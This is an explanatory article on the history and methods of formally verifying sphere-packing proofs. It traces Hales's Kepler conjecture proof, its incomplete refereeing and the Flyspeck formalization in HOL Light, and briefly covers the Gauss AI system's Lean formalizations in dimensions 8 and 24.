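# Flyspeck and Gauss: how long it took to formalize the sphere-packing proofs in 3, 8 and 24 dimensions

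## What it means to formalize a proof, and how the time can be measured

Flyspeck was a project to have computers check every logical step in the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest packing of equal balls in three-dimensional space. The mathematician Thomas Hales began it in January 2003, and it ended in August 2014. In early 2026 Gauss, an AI system from the company Math, Inc., did the same kind of work for the corresponding theorems in 8 and 24 dimensions. People had already done part of the 8-dimensional work, and Gauss finished it in five days. The 24-dimensional work took Gauss two weeks.

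Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language so exact that a computer can check each step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could check the steps by hand, but there are far too many. Until recently, people did all of the rewriting. When an AI system does it, starting from a text meant for human readers, this is called autoformalization.

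### Packings and density

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that do not overlap. The centres are enough to describe it. If every two centres are at least $s$ apart, balls of radius $s/2$ around them may touch but cannot overlap.

To find the density of a packing, take a large ball of radius $R$ around a fixed point, work out what share of its volume the packing fills, and let $R$ grow without bound. It is not obvious that the share settles down to a single value. For that reason *Sphere Packing in Lean*, the working text of the 8-dimensional project, uses the limit superior, which is roughly the highest value that the share keeps coming back to however large $R$ becomes:

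$$\Delta_{\mathcal P} = \limsup_{R\to\infty} \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(\mathcal P \cap B(0,R))}{\mathrm{Vol}(B(0,R))}$$

Scaling the balls and the gaps between them by the same factor does not change the density, so the size of the balls can be chosen for convenience. The sphere packing problem in a given dimension is to find the highest possible density.

In three dimensions, the face-centred cubic packing, which is how grocers stack oranges, has the highest possible density. It fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of space, about 74%. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) explains that this packing consists of flat hexagonal layers, each resting in pockets of the layer below, and that shifting some layers into a different set of pockets gives infinitely many other packings with the same density. The Kepler conjecture states only that no packing is denser than the face-centred cubic one.

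The densest sphere packing in eight dimensions has its centres at the points of the $E_8$ lattice. A point belongs to this lattice if its eight coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halves of odd numbers, and add up to an even number. Neighbouring points are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and the spheres fill $\pi^4/384$ of the space, about 25%. Maryna Viazovska proved that no packing is denser in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 8* (2016). Cohn, Kumar and colleagues proved the same for the Leech lattice in 24 dimensions in *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (2016). *The work of Maryna Viazovska* (2022) gives the density of that packing as $\pi^{12}/12!$, or about 0.2%.

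### From the statement to the kernel

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Flyspeck used two, HOL Light and Isabelle. Gauss wrote its sphere-packing proofs in a third, Lean.

The user first writes the statement of the theorem. The proof assistant checks that the statement is well formed (that it does not, say, add a number to a triangle) but not that it is true. The user then writes a proof script, a series of instructions such as "simplify both sides" or "apply this earlier theorem". The assistant expands these instructions into elementary steps of logic. The kernel, a small program at the core of the assistant, checks those steps and accepts or rejects the proof.

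The simplest theorem in LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* fits on one line:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl
```

In English, it reads "Theorem one-plus-one: one plus one equals two. Proof: both sides have the same value." In the code, the statement is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. The kernel computes both sides, gets 2 each time, and accepts the proof. The same proof would fail if the right-hand side were 3.

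Trust in a formal proof therefore does not depend on who wrote the script. A person or an AI system can write a bad script, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid step. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) describes the kernel of HOL Light as a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms.

Kernels can still have bugs, and in 2026 AI agents turned out to be good at finding them in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers responded by supplying several additional kernels, so that users can check one proof with all of them, and one of these kernels comes with its own formal proof of consistency (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Breitner (2026), who supervised the writing of that kernel, reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

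### Libraries, blueprints and gaps

Formalizers build on a library, a shared stock of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already accepted. Lean's library, mathlib, held nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code by October 2026, as Hales reports. Formalizers can cite a standard inequality from the library, but they have to supply anything it lacks before they can go on, and this can be a good part of the work on a large project. HOL Light suited Flyspeck because it already had strong libraries for real and complex analysis. Its geometry library then grew a great deal, largely under Flyspeck's influence.

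The formalizers also need a plan, called a blueprint, which sets out the proof in detail as small linked statements. *Sphere Packing in Lean*, for instance, defines density and then gives a lemma that scaling a packing and its container by the same factor does not change the share filled. The proof is a single line of algebra. The next lemma extends this to the limit. Someone can formalize either lemma without understanding modular forms, the much harder theory that the main proof needs. Flyspeck's blueprint was Hales's book *Dense Sphere Packings*, which the team wrote alongside the formal proof and revised whenever the formalization ran into trouble.

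People can work on a blueprint out of order because Lean lets them leave a proof blank by typing the keyword `sorry` in its place. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that Lean accepts the declaration with a warning, and other proofs can then use it. Morrison states the Kepler conjecture this way in *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, with the single line $\Delta_3 = \pi/\sqrt{18}$ followed by `sorry`. As of June 2026, nobody had supplied the proof in Lean. Flyspeck's proof is in other languages, and Morrison lists a good deal of geometry and certified arithmetic that mathlib would still need.

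A development is sorry-free if it contains no `sorry`. Looking at the final theorem is not quite enough to check this, since the gap may be in a lemma it depends on indirectly. The check uses axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, while `sorry` uses a special one from which anything can be proved. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official reference manual, gives an example in which adding one false axiom allows a single further line to prove that 2 = 5. Lean cannot determine whether a new axiom is safe, but it tracks which axioms each theorem depends on, including through other theorems, and can print the list. If only the three standard axioms appear, the proof has no hidden gap.

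### Why formal proofs are long, and what they prove

Written proofs leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. The mathematician Terence Tao (2023) needed 200 lines of Lean to formalize a proof of less than a page. On paper, Tao had asserted without proof that the function $\log(e^t + a)$ is convex, a routine calculus exercise, and then applied a standard inequality. Writing this out in Lean took about 50 lines. Later the same month, Tao (2023) formalized another part of the same paper, which took about an hour for each line of the written proof.

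*The "de Bruijn factor"*, a web page last changed in 2012, compares the compressed size of formal texts with that of the originals. For six of its nine texts, the formal version was between 3.1 and 4.1 times as large. The other three ratios varied widely, and one formal version was smaller than the original. The page suggests that people tend to pick texts their system can handle, so the figure of about four may not hold for research proofs.

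Formalization makes it certain that the proof establishes the formal statement, but the kernel cannot check whether that statement is the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$. Lean reports no error in this statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People eventually discover this kind of mistake because nobody can prove the theorem. A faulty statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is worse, because it can still be proved.

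The 8-dimensional packing theorem came closer to this than one might expect. Its Lean statement is one short line: the highest density in dimension 8 equals the density of the $E_8$ packing. What that line means depends on the definitions of its terms, and the blueprint gets one of them wrong. It requires centres to be at least $r$ apart but gives the balls radius $r$, so neighbours can overlap. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) prints the Lean code in full, and the code correctly uses half the separation as the radius. With the blueprint's radius, the balls around the $E_8$ points would have covered all of space, so both densities would have been 1. The theorem would still have been true, and easy to prove, but it would have been worthless as a result about sphere packing.

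Flyspeck's formal statement needs a reader too, because the team chose one that avoids limits. For every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number $c$ such that, for every $r \ge 1$, a ball of radius $r$ around the origin contains at most

$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

centres. Each small ball has $1/r^3$ of the container's volume, so dividing by $r^3$ turns the count into a density of at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$. The second term vanishes as $r$ grows. Balls that stick out over the edge of the container make a difference that vanishes in the same way. What remains is Kepler's claim, but it takes a person to see that.

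### What "how long it took" can mean

The dates at the start of this section give elapsed time, which is the calendar time from the start of a piece of work to its end. The end is usually clear, since it comes when the kernel accepts the last missing piece, but the start is more a matter of choice. Hales and colleagues count Flyspeck from its announcement at a conference in January 2003, although major work on the written part of the proof began only in 2008. Hariharan and colleagues make clear that Gauss started its five days of work with a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean that people had been writing since 2024, so the five days are the time it took to finish a formalization. The two weeks for dimension 24 are closer to the time for a complete formalization, since Gauss had only the original paper as input, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional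 sphere packing* (2026).

A work-year is the labour of one person working full time for a year. Unlike elapsed time, it accounts for how many people worked. Hales estimates that Flyspeck took about 20 work-years. For Gauss, it is hard to know what labour to count, because its developers built the system for many proofs. Math, Inc. gives no figure for the labour of building or running it.

An AI system also uses computing time to write the proof. When people write it, computing time hardly matters because their computers are idle most of the day. For Gauss, it matters as much as the elapsed time, because five days on a thousand machines uses a thousand times as much computing as five days on one. Math, Inc.'s announcement does not give the computing time either.

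The computing time needed to check a finished proof is a separate measure, and it is needed again each time someone repeats the check. The usual unit is the CPU hour, one hour of computation on one processor core. Flyspeck's main theorem takes about five hours to check from the proof scripts, or forty minutes from a recording of the logical steps. That theorem assumes the results of some large calculations, and checking the hardest of them takes about 5,000 CPU hours. By contrast, de Moura reports that one of Lean's new kernels checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Checking time thus depends heavily on how much calculation a proof contains, not just on its length.

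Lines of code measure the size of the finished formalization, though people often use them as a stand-in for effort. Flyspeck has about 500,000 lines. Gauss took the 8-dimensional project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a later clean-up cut it to 60,000 without changing the theorem it proved. Lines of HOL Light and lines of Lean also aren't equivalent units.

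## 1998 to 2006: Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and the referees who could not certify it

In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no packing of equal balls in three dimensions has a density above $\pi/\sqrt{18}$, about 0.74048. Kepler had asserted this in 1611, in a booklet about snowflakes. Gauss proved it in 1831 for packings whose centres form a lattice. Irregular packings are much harder to control, and mathematicians spent much of the twentieth century lowering the upper bound on their density. *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 1998) lists their bounds, including 0.884 in 1919, 0.7797 in 1958 and 0.7731 in 1993.

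### Why Voronoi cells are not enough

A packing has infinitely many balls, so a proof must reduce the problem to a finite one. The obvious way is to give each ball a share of space and show that no share can be too small. The Voronoi cell of a ball is the set of points closer to its centre than to any other centre. If the balls have radius 1, every Voronoi cell in the face-centred cubic packing is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces and a volume of $\sqrt{32}$, about 5.66. The ball inside has volume $4\pi/3$, so it fills exactly $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of the cell. If no packing had a cell smaller than $\sqrt{32}$, the Kepler conjecture would follow.

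This argument works for discs in the plane but fails in three dimensions. Twelve balls can touch a central ball at the middles of the faces of a regular dodecahedron. The central ball's cell is then that dodecahedron, which has a volume of about 5.55, and the ball fills 75.5% of it. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so there must be looser cells nearby. Bounding each cell separately leaves these looser cells out, so it cannot prove a density bound below 75.5%.

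Hales first tried a different partition, the Delaunay decomposition, which cuts space into tetrahedra with ball centres at their corners. It has a similar problem, because four balls that all touch one another fill about 78% of the tetrahedron between their centres, while the face-centred cubic packing fills only about 74% of space. That packing consists of such tetrahedra and of regular octahedra, which are only 72% full and take up two thirds of the space.

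László Fejes Tóth had proposed in 1953 to average the volumes of up to 13 neighbouring Voronoi cells, and in 1964 he suggested that computers might find the minimum. His version is plausible, but nobody has proved it. In 1994 Hales turned to a hybrid of the Voronoi and Delaunay partitions, which the 1998 proof uses.

### From infinitely many balls to one

The proof starts with some bookkeeping, which Hales sets out in *A Computer Verification of the Kepler Conjecture*. Write $\Omega(v)$ for the Voronoi cell around a centre $v$. Suppose there is a correction $a(v)$, which can be positive for cramped cells and negative for roomy ones, such that for every centre

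$$\sqrt{32} \le \mathrm{vol}(\Omega(v)) + a(v).$$

Suppose also that the corrections nearly cancel, so that over all centres in a container of radius $r$ they add up to at most a constant times $r^2$. Summing the inequality over those centres then shows that $\sqrt{32}$ times the number of balls is at most the volume of the container plus a term of order $r^2$. Since each ball has volume $4\pi/3$, the density in the container is at most $\pi/\sqrt{18} + C/r$ for some constant $C$, the same kind of bound as in Flyspeck's formal statement.

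Hales and Ferguson looked for such a correction by building a region around each centre, a "decomposition star", whose shape depends only on the other centres within distance 4. They gave each star a score. For the simplest pieces, tetrahedra with balls at their corners, the score is the volume of the piece that the balls fill minus a constant times the total volume of the piece. The constant is the density of the regular octahedron, about 0.72. A regular octahedron therefore scores zero, and a regular tetrahedron with edges of length 2 scores about 0.0554. Hales used this value as the unit and wrote it as pt. Eight tetrahedra and six octahedra meet at each centre of the face-centred cubic packing, so each of its stars scores 8 pt.

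Other shapes need more complicated rules. One paper takes 49 pages to define the partition and the scoring, according to Jeffrey Lagarias, who edited Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011). Under these rules, the Kepler conjecture follows if no star scores more than 8 pt. This is a finite problem, but it has nearly 150 variables, and Hales notes that most researchers considered general nonlinear problems of that size hopeless.

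### Ruling out every counterexample

Suppose that some star scores more than 8 pt. Take all the centres within 2.51 of the central one, join any two that are at most 2.51 apart, and project the lines onto a sphere around the central ball. The result is a planar graph, a network of points joined by lines that do not cross. The face-centred cubic packing gives a graph with 12 points, whose lines form 8 triangles and 6 quadrilaterals.

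*The Kepler Conjecture*, the last paper of the 1998 series, showed that the graph of any counterexample must meet seven conditions. Hales called graphs that meet them tame. For example, each face has between three and eight sides, at most six faces meet at a point, and there are at least eight triangles. Another condition is that the faces can be assigned weights that total less than 14.8, with each weight at least a set minimum that depends on the face's number of sides.

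A computer program then searched for all tame graphs. It started from a single polygon, added faces in every possible way, and dropped any unfinished graph that could no longer become tame. The resulting list had 5,128 graphs. Extra graphs on the list would only add cases to exclude, but a missing tame graph would leave a gap in the proof.

Three of the graphs needed separate treatment. Two belong to the face-centred cubic packing and the equally dense hexagonal close packing. For these, Hales showed directly that the score is at most 8 pt and that only the arrangements in those two packings reach that score. The third graph comes from twelve balls around a central one, with one at each pole and two rings of five between them. This arrangement comes so close to breaking the bound that Ferguson devoted his doctoral thesis to it.

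For the rest, Hales used linear programs. A linear program maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, and computers can solve even big ones quickly. The real constraints on the balls are not linear, so Hales replaced them with looser linear ones. Loosening the constraints cannot lower the maximum, so if the linear program's maximum is below 8 pt, no arrangement of balls with that graph can be a counterexample. When a program's bound was not good enough, Hales split the case into smaller ones and solved a program for each. A typical program had 100 to 200 variables and 1,000 to 2,000 constraints, and the proof used nearly 100,000 such programs. General methods cut the list to under 100 graphs, which Hales eliminated one by one.

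All of this depends on about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, which supply facts about small clusters of balls. One of them concerns a tetrahedron with edges $y_1,\dots,y_6$ and score $\gamma$:

$$\gamma(y_1,\dots,y_6) \le \mathrm{pt} \quad\text{whenever } 2 \le y_i \le 2.51 \text{ for all } i.$$

No tetrahedron with edges in this range scores more than the regular one with edges of length 2. The two sides of the inequality are equal when all six edges have length 2, so there is almost no room for rounding errors near that point. Most of the inequalities have at most six variables, because six edge lengths determine a tetrahedron. The computer proved them with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval certain to contain it.

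### What was text and what was code

Hales describes the full proof in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* as a 300-page text and three computer programs, one each for the tame graphs, the linear programs and the nonlinear inequalities. Many accounts instead give the figures for the original submission, 250 pages and three gigabytes of code and data. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, gave those figures in a talk that Thomas (2004) reported in *Welcome to the maths lab*.

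In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Harrison and colleagues count well over 50,000 lines of Hales's own code in the computer part of the proof, written in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages, and another 137,000 lines of C by Ferguson. A 1990s proof of the four-colour theorem, the best-known earlier theorem to need a computer, used fewer than 3,000 lines of C. The calculations for the Kepler proof ran over four years in thousands of separate executions, and some of them were later hard to find in the posted files. The programmers had optimized the code heavily to get the running time down to days or weeks, and they often left no comments explaining what they had done.

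The one real safeguard was that Hales and Ferguson wrote independent programs for the inequalities and compared the results to catch bugs. But by 1998 nearly every part of the argument relied on some computer result, so the text was not a complete proof without the code.

### The review at the *Annals of Mathematics*

The *Annals*, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics, had invited Hales to submit the proof. It held a conference to start the review, and in 1999 a panel of twelve referees began work under Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. Most journals use one to three referees. Much of the checking took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

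The manuscript was hard to check because Hales and Ferguson had written it as a set of separate papers while the work was going on, and the notation and definitions changed from one to the next. The editors asked for a rewrite, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it.

In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it. They had found no errors. MacPherson said in the talk, "Everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said", but there was too much for them to look at everything. He had hoped that a complete check would build confidence in computer proofs, and he concluded, "We failed". He also wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify the proof in the future, because they had run out of energy. According to Hales, they became exhausted and quit.

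The referees checked some parts of the proof much more closely than others. Hales and colleagues write that they gave only "a passing glance" to the program that lists the tame graphs, which has more than 2,000 lines of Java. A single omission would have mattered more in this program than in any other.

An abridged version of the proof, Hales's *A proof of the Kepler conjecture*, appeared in the *Annals* in 2005 and takes up 121 pages. The detailed proof followed in 2006 as six papers in *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, nearly eight years after submission. In the official account of Flyspeck, Hales and colleagues state that the proof was published without complete certification from the referees.

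The *Annals* at first planned to print a warning with the paper but, according to experimentalmath.info's *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing*, left it out in the end. When the paper was published, the editors issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, now on Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of such a proof in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, and instead examine how the authors guarded against errors, for instance by using interval arithmetic or repeating calculations. This policy allows a journal to publish a theorem even if nobody outside the team has checked all of its proof.

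### Why Hales wanted a formal proof

The remaining 1% of doubt mattered because most mathematicians had already believed the conjecture for centuries, and the point of a proof was to replace that belief with certainty. The 99% was also only the referees' impression, since nobody could calculate the chance of a bug in nearly 190,000 lines of code.

Another reason for caution was that a faulty proof of the Kepler conjecture had already passed peer review. Wu-Yi Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, had announced it in 1990. Reviewers at the *Annals* found difficulties in it, and Hsiang took the paper to another journal, which published it in 1993. Hales then published counterexamples to some of its claims, and specialists came to agree that the proof had serious gaps.

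The 1998 proof also had a gap, which Hales's team found while preparing a more detailed text for formalization. The gap was in the written mathematics, which the referees were supposed to have checked successfully, rather than in the code that had exhausted them. In the step that reduces the regions around a ball to simple polygons, the proof slides a group of points rigidly across the sphere until they link up with the others. It had overlooked the possibility that some nearby point, hidden behind a line of the graph, might block the way. Hales and colleagues proved that this never happens, so the claim was correct, but the repair fills about a dozen pages.

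Hales has since written that he started Flyspeck out of frustration, to bypass the referees, but also because he was convinced that formalization would become important to mathematics. The order of events fits this account, since the referees' report came half a year before Hales announced Flyspeck in January 2003, although experimentalmath.info dates the report to 2003. A formal proof would check the text and the programs to the same standard, without relying on a reviewer's stamina. When the project was complete, Hales said of the referees, "Their opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters."

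At the launch, only Hales and Sean McLaughlin, a graduate student, had definitely signed up. Hales expected the project to take about 20 work-years. Some later accounts, including experimentalmath.info's, incorrectly give this as 20 years.

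## 2003 to 2014: formalizing the written part of the Kepler proof

Flyspeck had to formalize both the text of the Kepler proof and its three computer programs. For the first five years the team worked mainly on the programs, because it was not clear that a proof assistant could handle such large calculations. The text was less risky because formalizers already knew how to formalize ordinary mathematics, but it was long, and Hales eventually replaced much of it.

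The name Flyspeck comes from FPK, the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". According to the project's code repository, it came from searching an English dictionary for words with those letters in that order.

### From the announcement to the half-way report

The first solid result came from Munich, where Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow used Isabelle to verify the program that lists the tame graphs. They finished in December 2005, according to *The Changing Nature of Proof*, a University of Pittsburgh press release from February 2006. Hales's estimate of 20 work-years appeared as "up to 20 years" in the same press office's *Pitt in Brief* in September 2009.

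Hales spent much of 2007 rewriting the text. In January 2008 he replied by email to a sceptical essay about the project. The logician Scott (2008) forwarded the reply to a mailing list in *Hersh on Flyspeck*. Hales thought Flyspeck was on schedule and the text was at most six to eight work-years from completion. One graduate student in Pittsburgh was working on it with him, and he had just recruited at least one more from a course he had taught in Hanoi.

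Major work on formalizing the text began later in 2008, with money from the US National Science Foundation. Jason Rute, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and a group in Hanoi started on the revised text. In February 2009 Hales and colleagues estimated that the whole project was about half complete, though they described the text formalization as "still at an early stage". Their estimate was close in calendar time, as the project had been announced 73 months earlier and took another 66 months to finish.

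Later in 2009, the Institute of Mathematics in Hanoi hosted a conference on formal proofs and Flyspeck. In the official account, Hales and colleagues credit this conference with turning the project into a large international collaboration.

### Rewriting the proof

Formalizers usually start from a proof that other mathematicians have simplified over the years. Hales had only his own recent one, which the referees had not certified. As he filled in the details, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Much of the length came from the decomposition stars, the complicated regions around each ball in the 1998 proof.

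In 2007 the mathematician Christian Marchal proposed a different way of dividing up space. He seemed at first to claim a new proof of the Kepler conjecture, but his calculations were incomplete and he withdrew the claim. His partition was still very useful to Flyspeck because its rules were much simpler to state and reason about, although it required more cases and longer computer calculations. Hales dropped the decomposition stars and rebuilt the proof around Marchal's cells, which shortened the text to about 300 pages.

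The new proof also reduces the problem to one ball and its neighbours, but the final inequality is much easier to state. Put the centre of one ball of radius 1 at the origin, and let $V$ be the set of other centres at distances between 2 and 2.52 from it. Give a centre at distance $t$ the weight

$$f(t) = \frac{2.52 - t}{2.52 - 2}.$$

A ball that touches the central one has weight 1, and the weight falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. The "local annulus inequality" states that the weights never add up to more than 12:

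$$\sum_{v \in V} f(\lVert v \rVert) \le 12.$$

In the face-centred cubic packing, twelve balls touch the central one and the next nearest centres are $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ away, so the sum is exactly 12. It is enough to consider sets of at most 15 centres.

This inequality involves only distances, but density depends on volume, so a second inequality is needed to connect them. It uses a number calculated for each cell from the cell's volume, angles and edge lengths, and states that the total for certain clusters of cells is never negative. Hales's book leaves the proof of this second inequality to the computer, which has to check hundreds of smaller inequalities. The Kepler conjecture follows from the two inequalities and the other computer results.

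Hales also replaced planar graphs. A drawing of a graph is easy to understand but awkward to formalize, because proofs about it depend on facts about curves in the plane. In 2005 he switched to hypermaps, which Georges Gonthier had used to formalize the four-colour theorem. A hypermap is a finite set with three permutations $e$, $n$ and $f$ that give the identity when composed:

$$e \circ n \circ f = I.$$

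Replacing each line of a graph on a sphere with two arrows, one in each direction, turns the graph into a hypermap. The permutation $e$ sends an arrow to its reverse, $n$ sends it to the next arrow around its starting point, and $f$ sends it to the next arrow around a face. The cycles of these three permutations are the graph's lines, points and faces. A connected hypermap is planar if the number of points minus lines plus faces is 2. A computer can check this by counting, without representing any curves.

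Every concept in a formal proof needs its own stock of lemmas, so Hales tried to use few concepts. He also made the chapters as independent as he could and split long proofs into short lemmas, so that people in different countries could work at the same time. The new proof used computers freely, rather than only as a last resort as in 1998, which eliminated many laborious hand arguments.

The main estimate, the hardest part of the 1998 text, was still the hardest part to formalize after the rewriting. The extra detail it needed fills the first part of an unpublished 84-page appendix to the book.

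In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who copy the original proof faithfully, and revisionists, who try to improve it. He counts himself a revisionist. Each week he asked himself whether formalizing the existing proof or revising the mathematics would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he always chose revision. He says he did so because he is a mathematician and because the proof had never been properly reviewed.

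Much of the work on Flyspeck was therefore mathematical research and writing. Flyspeck also did not verify the 1998 proof, because the team formalized a different one. The team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way, but Hales and colleagues point out that they cannot vouch for the original text or code.

### Building the libraries

Hales chose HOL Light on the advice of Freek Wiedijk, a specialist in proof assistants. It had a library for analysis and was easy to learn. John Harrison of Intel, who had written HOL Light, added most of the general mathematics that Flyspeck needed.

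Much of this was standard university mathematics, such as vectors, continuous functions, derivatives and convex sets. Flyspeck needed only three dimensions, but Harrison proved most of it for any number of dimensions so that others could use it too.

Volume took longer. By early 2009 the library had a general theory of integration and measure, including proofs that the combined volume of two separate solids is the sum of their volumes and that every bounded convex set has a volume. But it had few tools for calculating the volume of a particular solid. Flyspeck needed these calculations for only a few basic shapes, including the ball, the tetrahedron and the right circular cone.

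Harrison also automated some steps that people hardly notice on paper. Geometers often write "without loss of generality, let the first point be the origin and the second lie on the $x$-axis". A proof assistant requires a proof that moving everything in this way doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Harrison's tool builds this proof from a stored list of theorems about which properties stay the same under shifting, rotating and scaling.

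Another tool dealt with routine inequalities. Hales had collected about 200 elementary lemmas from the 1998 proof, many of them about whether a few points can lie at given distances from one another. They had been among the hardest parts for readers, who had to rely on geometric intuition. In coordinates, such a lemma becomes a statement about real numbers, which a program can try to prove by writing expressions as sums of squares. Suppose, for instance, that $x$ is a root of $ax^2 + bx + c$, and the goal is to show that $b^2 \ge 4ac$. The program finds the identity

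$$b^2 - 4ac = (2ax+b)^2 - 4a(ax^2+bx+c).$$

The last term is zero because $x$ is a root, and a square cannot be negative, so the claim follows. The search can use any outside software, even if it is unreliable, because HOL Light only has to check the identity. The method took one second to prove the simple Flyspeck lemma that if two of three ball centres are less than $\sqrt8$ apart, the third lies outside the sphere whose diameter is the segment between them. This lemma has nine variables when written in coordinates. Harder inequalities needed the specialized methods that the team developed for the computer calculations.

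### Finding lemmas and keeping two texts in step

HOL Light users have to cite almost every theorem by name, so they need to find a lemma in the library before they can use it. By Hales's account, much of the time spent writing proof scripts went into searching. Harrison and Roland Zumkeller, a doctoral student in Paris, built a tool that searched for theorems by name or by the form of their statements. Typing `pi = x` brought up formulas for $\pi$, and `a cross (b + c)` found the rule for expanding a cross product. Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches.

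The team also had to keep the book and the formal proof in agreement while both were changing. Lemma numbers shifted with every revision, so the team gave each lemma a random seven-letter code and used it in both places. For example, OUIJTWY is the lemma that the two acute angles of a right triangle add up to $\pi/2$. The codes let the team trace a lemma through any number of versions, but someone still had to make each change twice. Hales writes that this took considerable effort.

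*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) contrasts Flyspeck's book with the software that recent teams use to keep the written and formal proofs side by side.

### The people

The official account has 22 authors. Most belonged to Hales's group in Pittsburgh, Nipkow's group in Munich, or the Hanoi group, which did much of the text formalization. Members often travelled between the three cities. The Flyspeck project's completion announcement names Hoang Le Truong of the Hanoi group as chief formalizer and lists eight more people under text formalization, including Rute. Ta Thi Hoai An and Mark Adams managed the project, and Alexey Solovyev, Hales's doctoral student, was chief programmer.

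Flyspeck led directly to five doctoral theses, by Bauer, Obua, Zumkeller, Magron and Solovyev, all of which deal with the computer calculations. Formalizing the written part of the proof was just as necessary but apparently harder to turn into a thesis.

The work was easy to divide because a lemma's formal statement specifies exactly what has to be proved. Anyone could prove a lemma anywhere, by any method, and the others could use it without reading the proof. The contributors could therefore keep their own styles. Harrison wrote compact proofs, and Hales used personal shortcuts that produced long scripts from a few keystrokes. The Hanoi group wrote its own commands, some with Vietnamese names such as `nhanh` ("fast").

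### The theorem in HOL Light

HOL Light uses keyboard characters for logical symbols: `!` means "for all", `?` means "there exists", `/\` means "and", and `==>` means "implies". HOL Light treats a whole number marked with `&` as a real number.

The formal statement first needs a definition of a packing. The balls have radius 1, and `V` is the set of their centres. For any two points `u` and `v` of `V`, the definition requires that `dist(u,v) < &2 ==> u = v`, which means that two points less than 2 apart must be the same point.

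The code for the Kepler conjecture itself has four parts:

| HOL Light | In words |
|---|---|
| `!V. packing V ==>` | for every packing, |
| `?c. !r. &1 <= r ==>` | there is a number $c$ such that, whenever $r$ is at least 1, |
| `&(CARD(V INTER ball(vec 0,r)))` | the number of centres within distance $r$ of the origin |
| `<= pi * r pow 3 / sqrt(&18) + c * r pow 2` | is at most $\pi r^3/\sqrt{18} + c\,r^2$ |

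The team chose to count centres instead of measuring volume, so a reader can check the statement without knowing Harrison's theory of volume, which the proof needs. The statement lets $c$ depend on the packing, although a single value works for all packings. A later calculation on paper gave 24,373 as one such value.

The main theorem that HOL Light accepted has two conditions:

```
the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
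  ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The team proved a theorem stating that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. This theorem covers the whole written part of the proof and the linear programs. The team proved the two conditions separately.

### Completion and totals

The team announced that Flyspeck was complete on 10 August 2014. It submitted the official account to the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* that November and posted a preprint in January 2015. The journal accepted the paper in December 2016, after two years of review, and published it in 2017. This time the review had a clear outcome. An anonymous referee repeated the entire verification, including the long calculations.

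When Mark Adams passed on the announcement, he wrote that the half-million lines of proof scripts expand into billions of elementary steps. An ordinary laptop can check the main theorem in five hours.

Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years, the same figure he predicted in 2003. His prediction may have influenced the later estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, the labour was equivalent to fewer than two people working full time for eleven and a half years. The estimate also implies about 25,000 lines per work-year, or around 100 per working day, including the time spent rewriting the mathematics. So Flyspeck took this long in large part because few people worked on it at once, especially before 2008.

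### What Hales later criticized

Outside Harrison's libraries, the team usually proved lemmas only in the narrow form that Flyspeck needed. For example, the proof avoids matrices and integration over curved surfaces, and it uses only a special case of the Jordan curve theorem. By that theorem, a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Proving only narrow lemmas saved work but left little that other projects could reuse.

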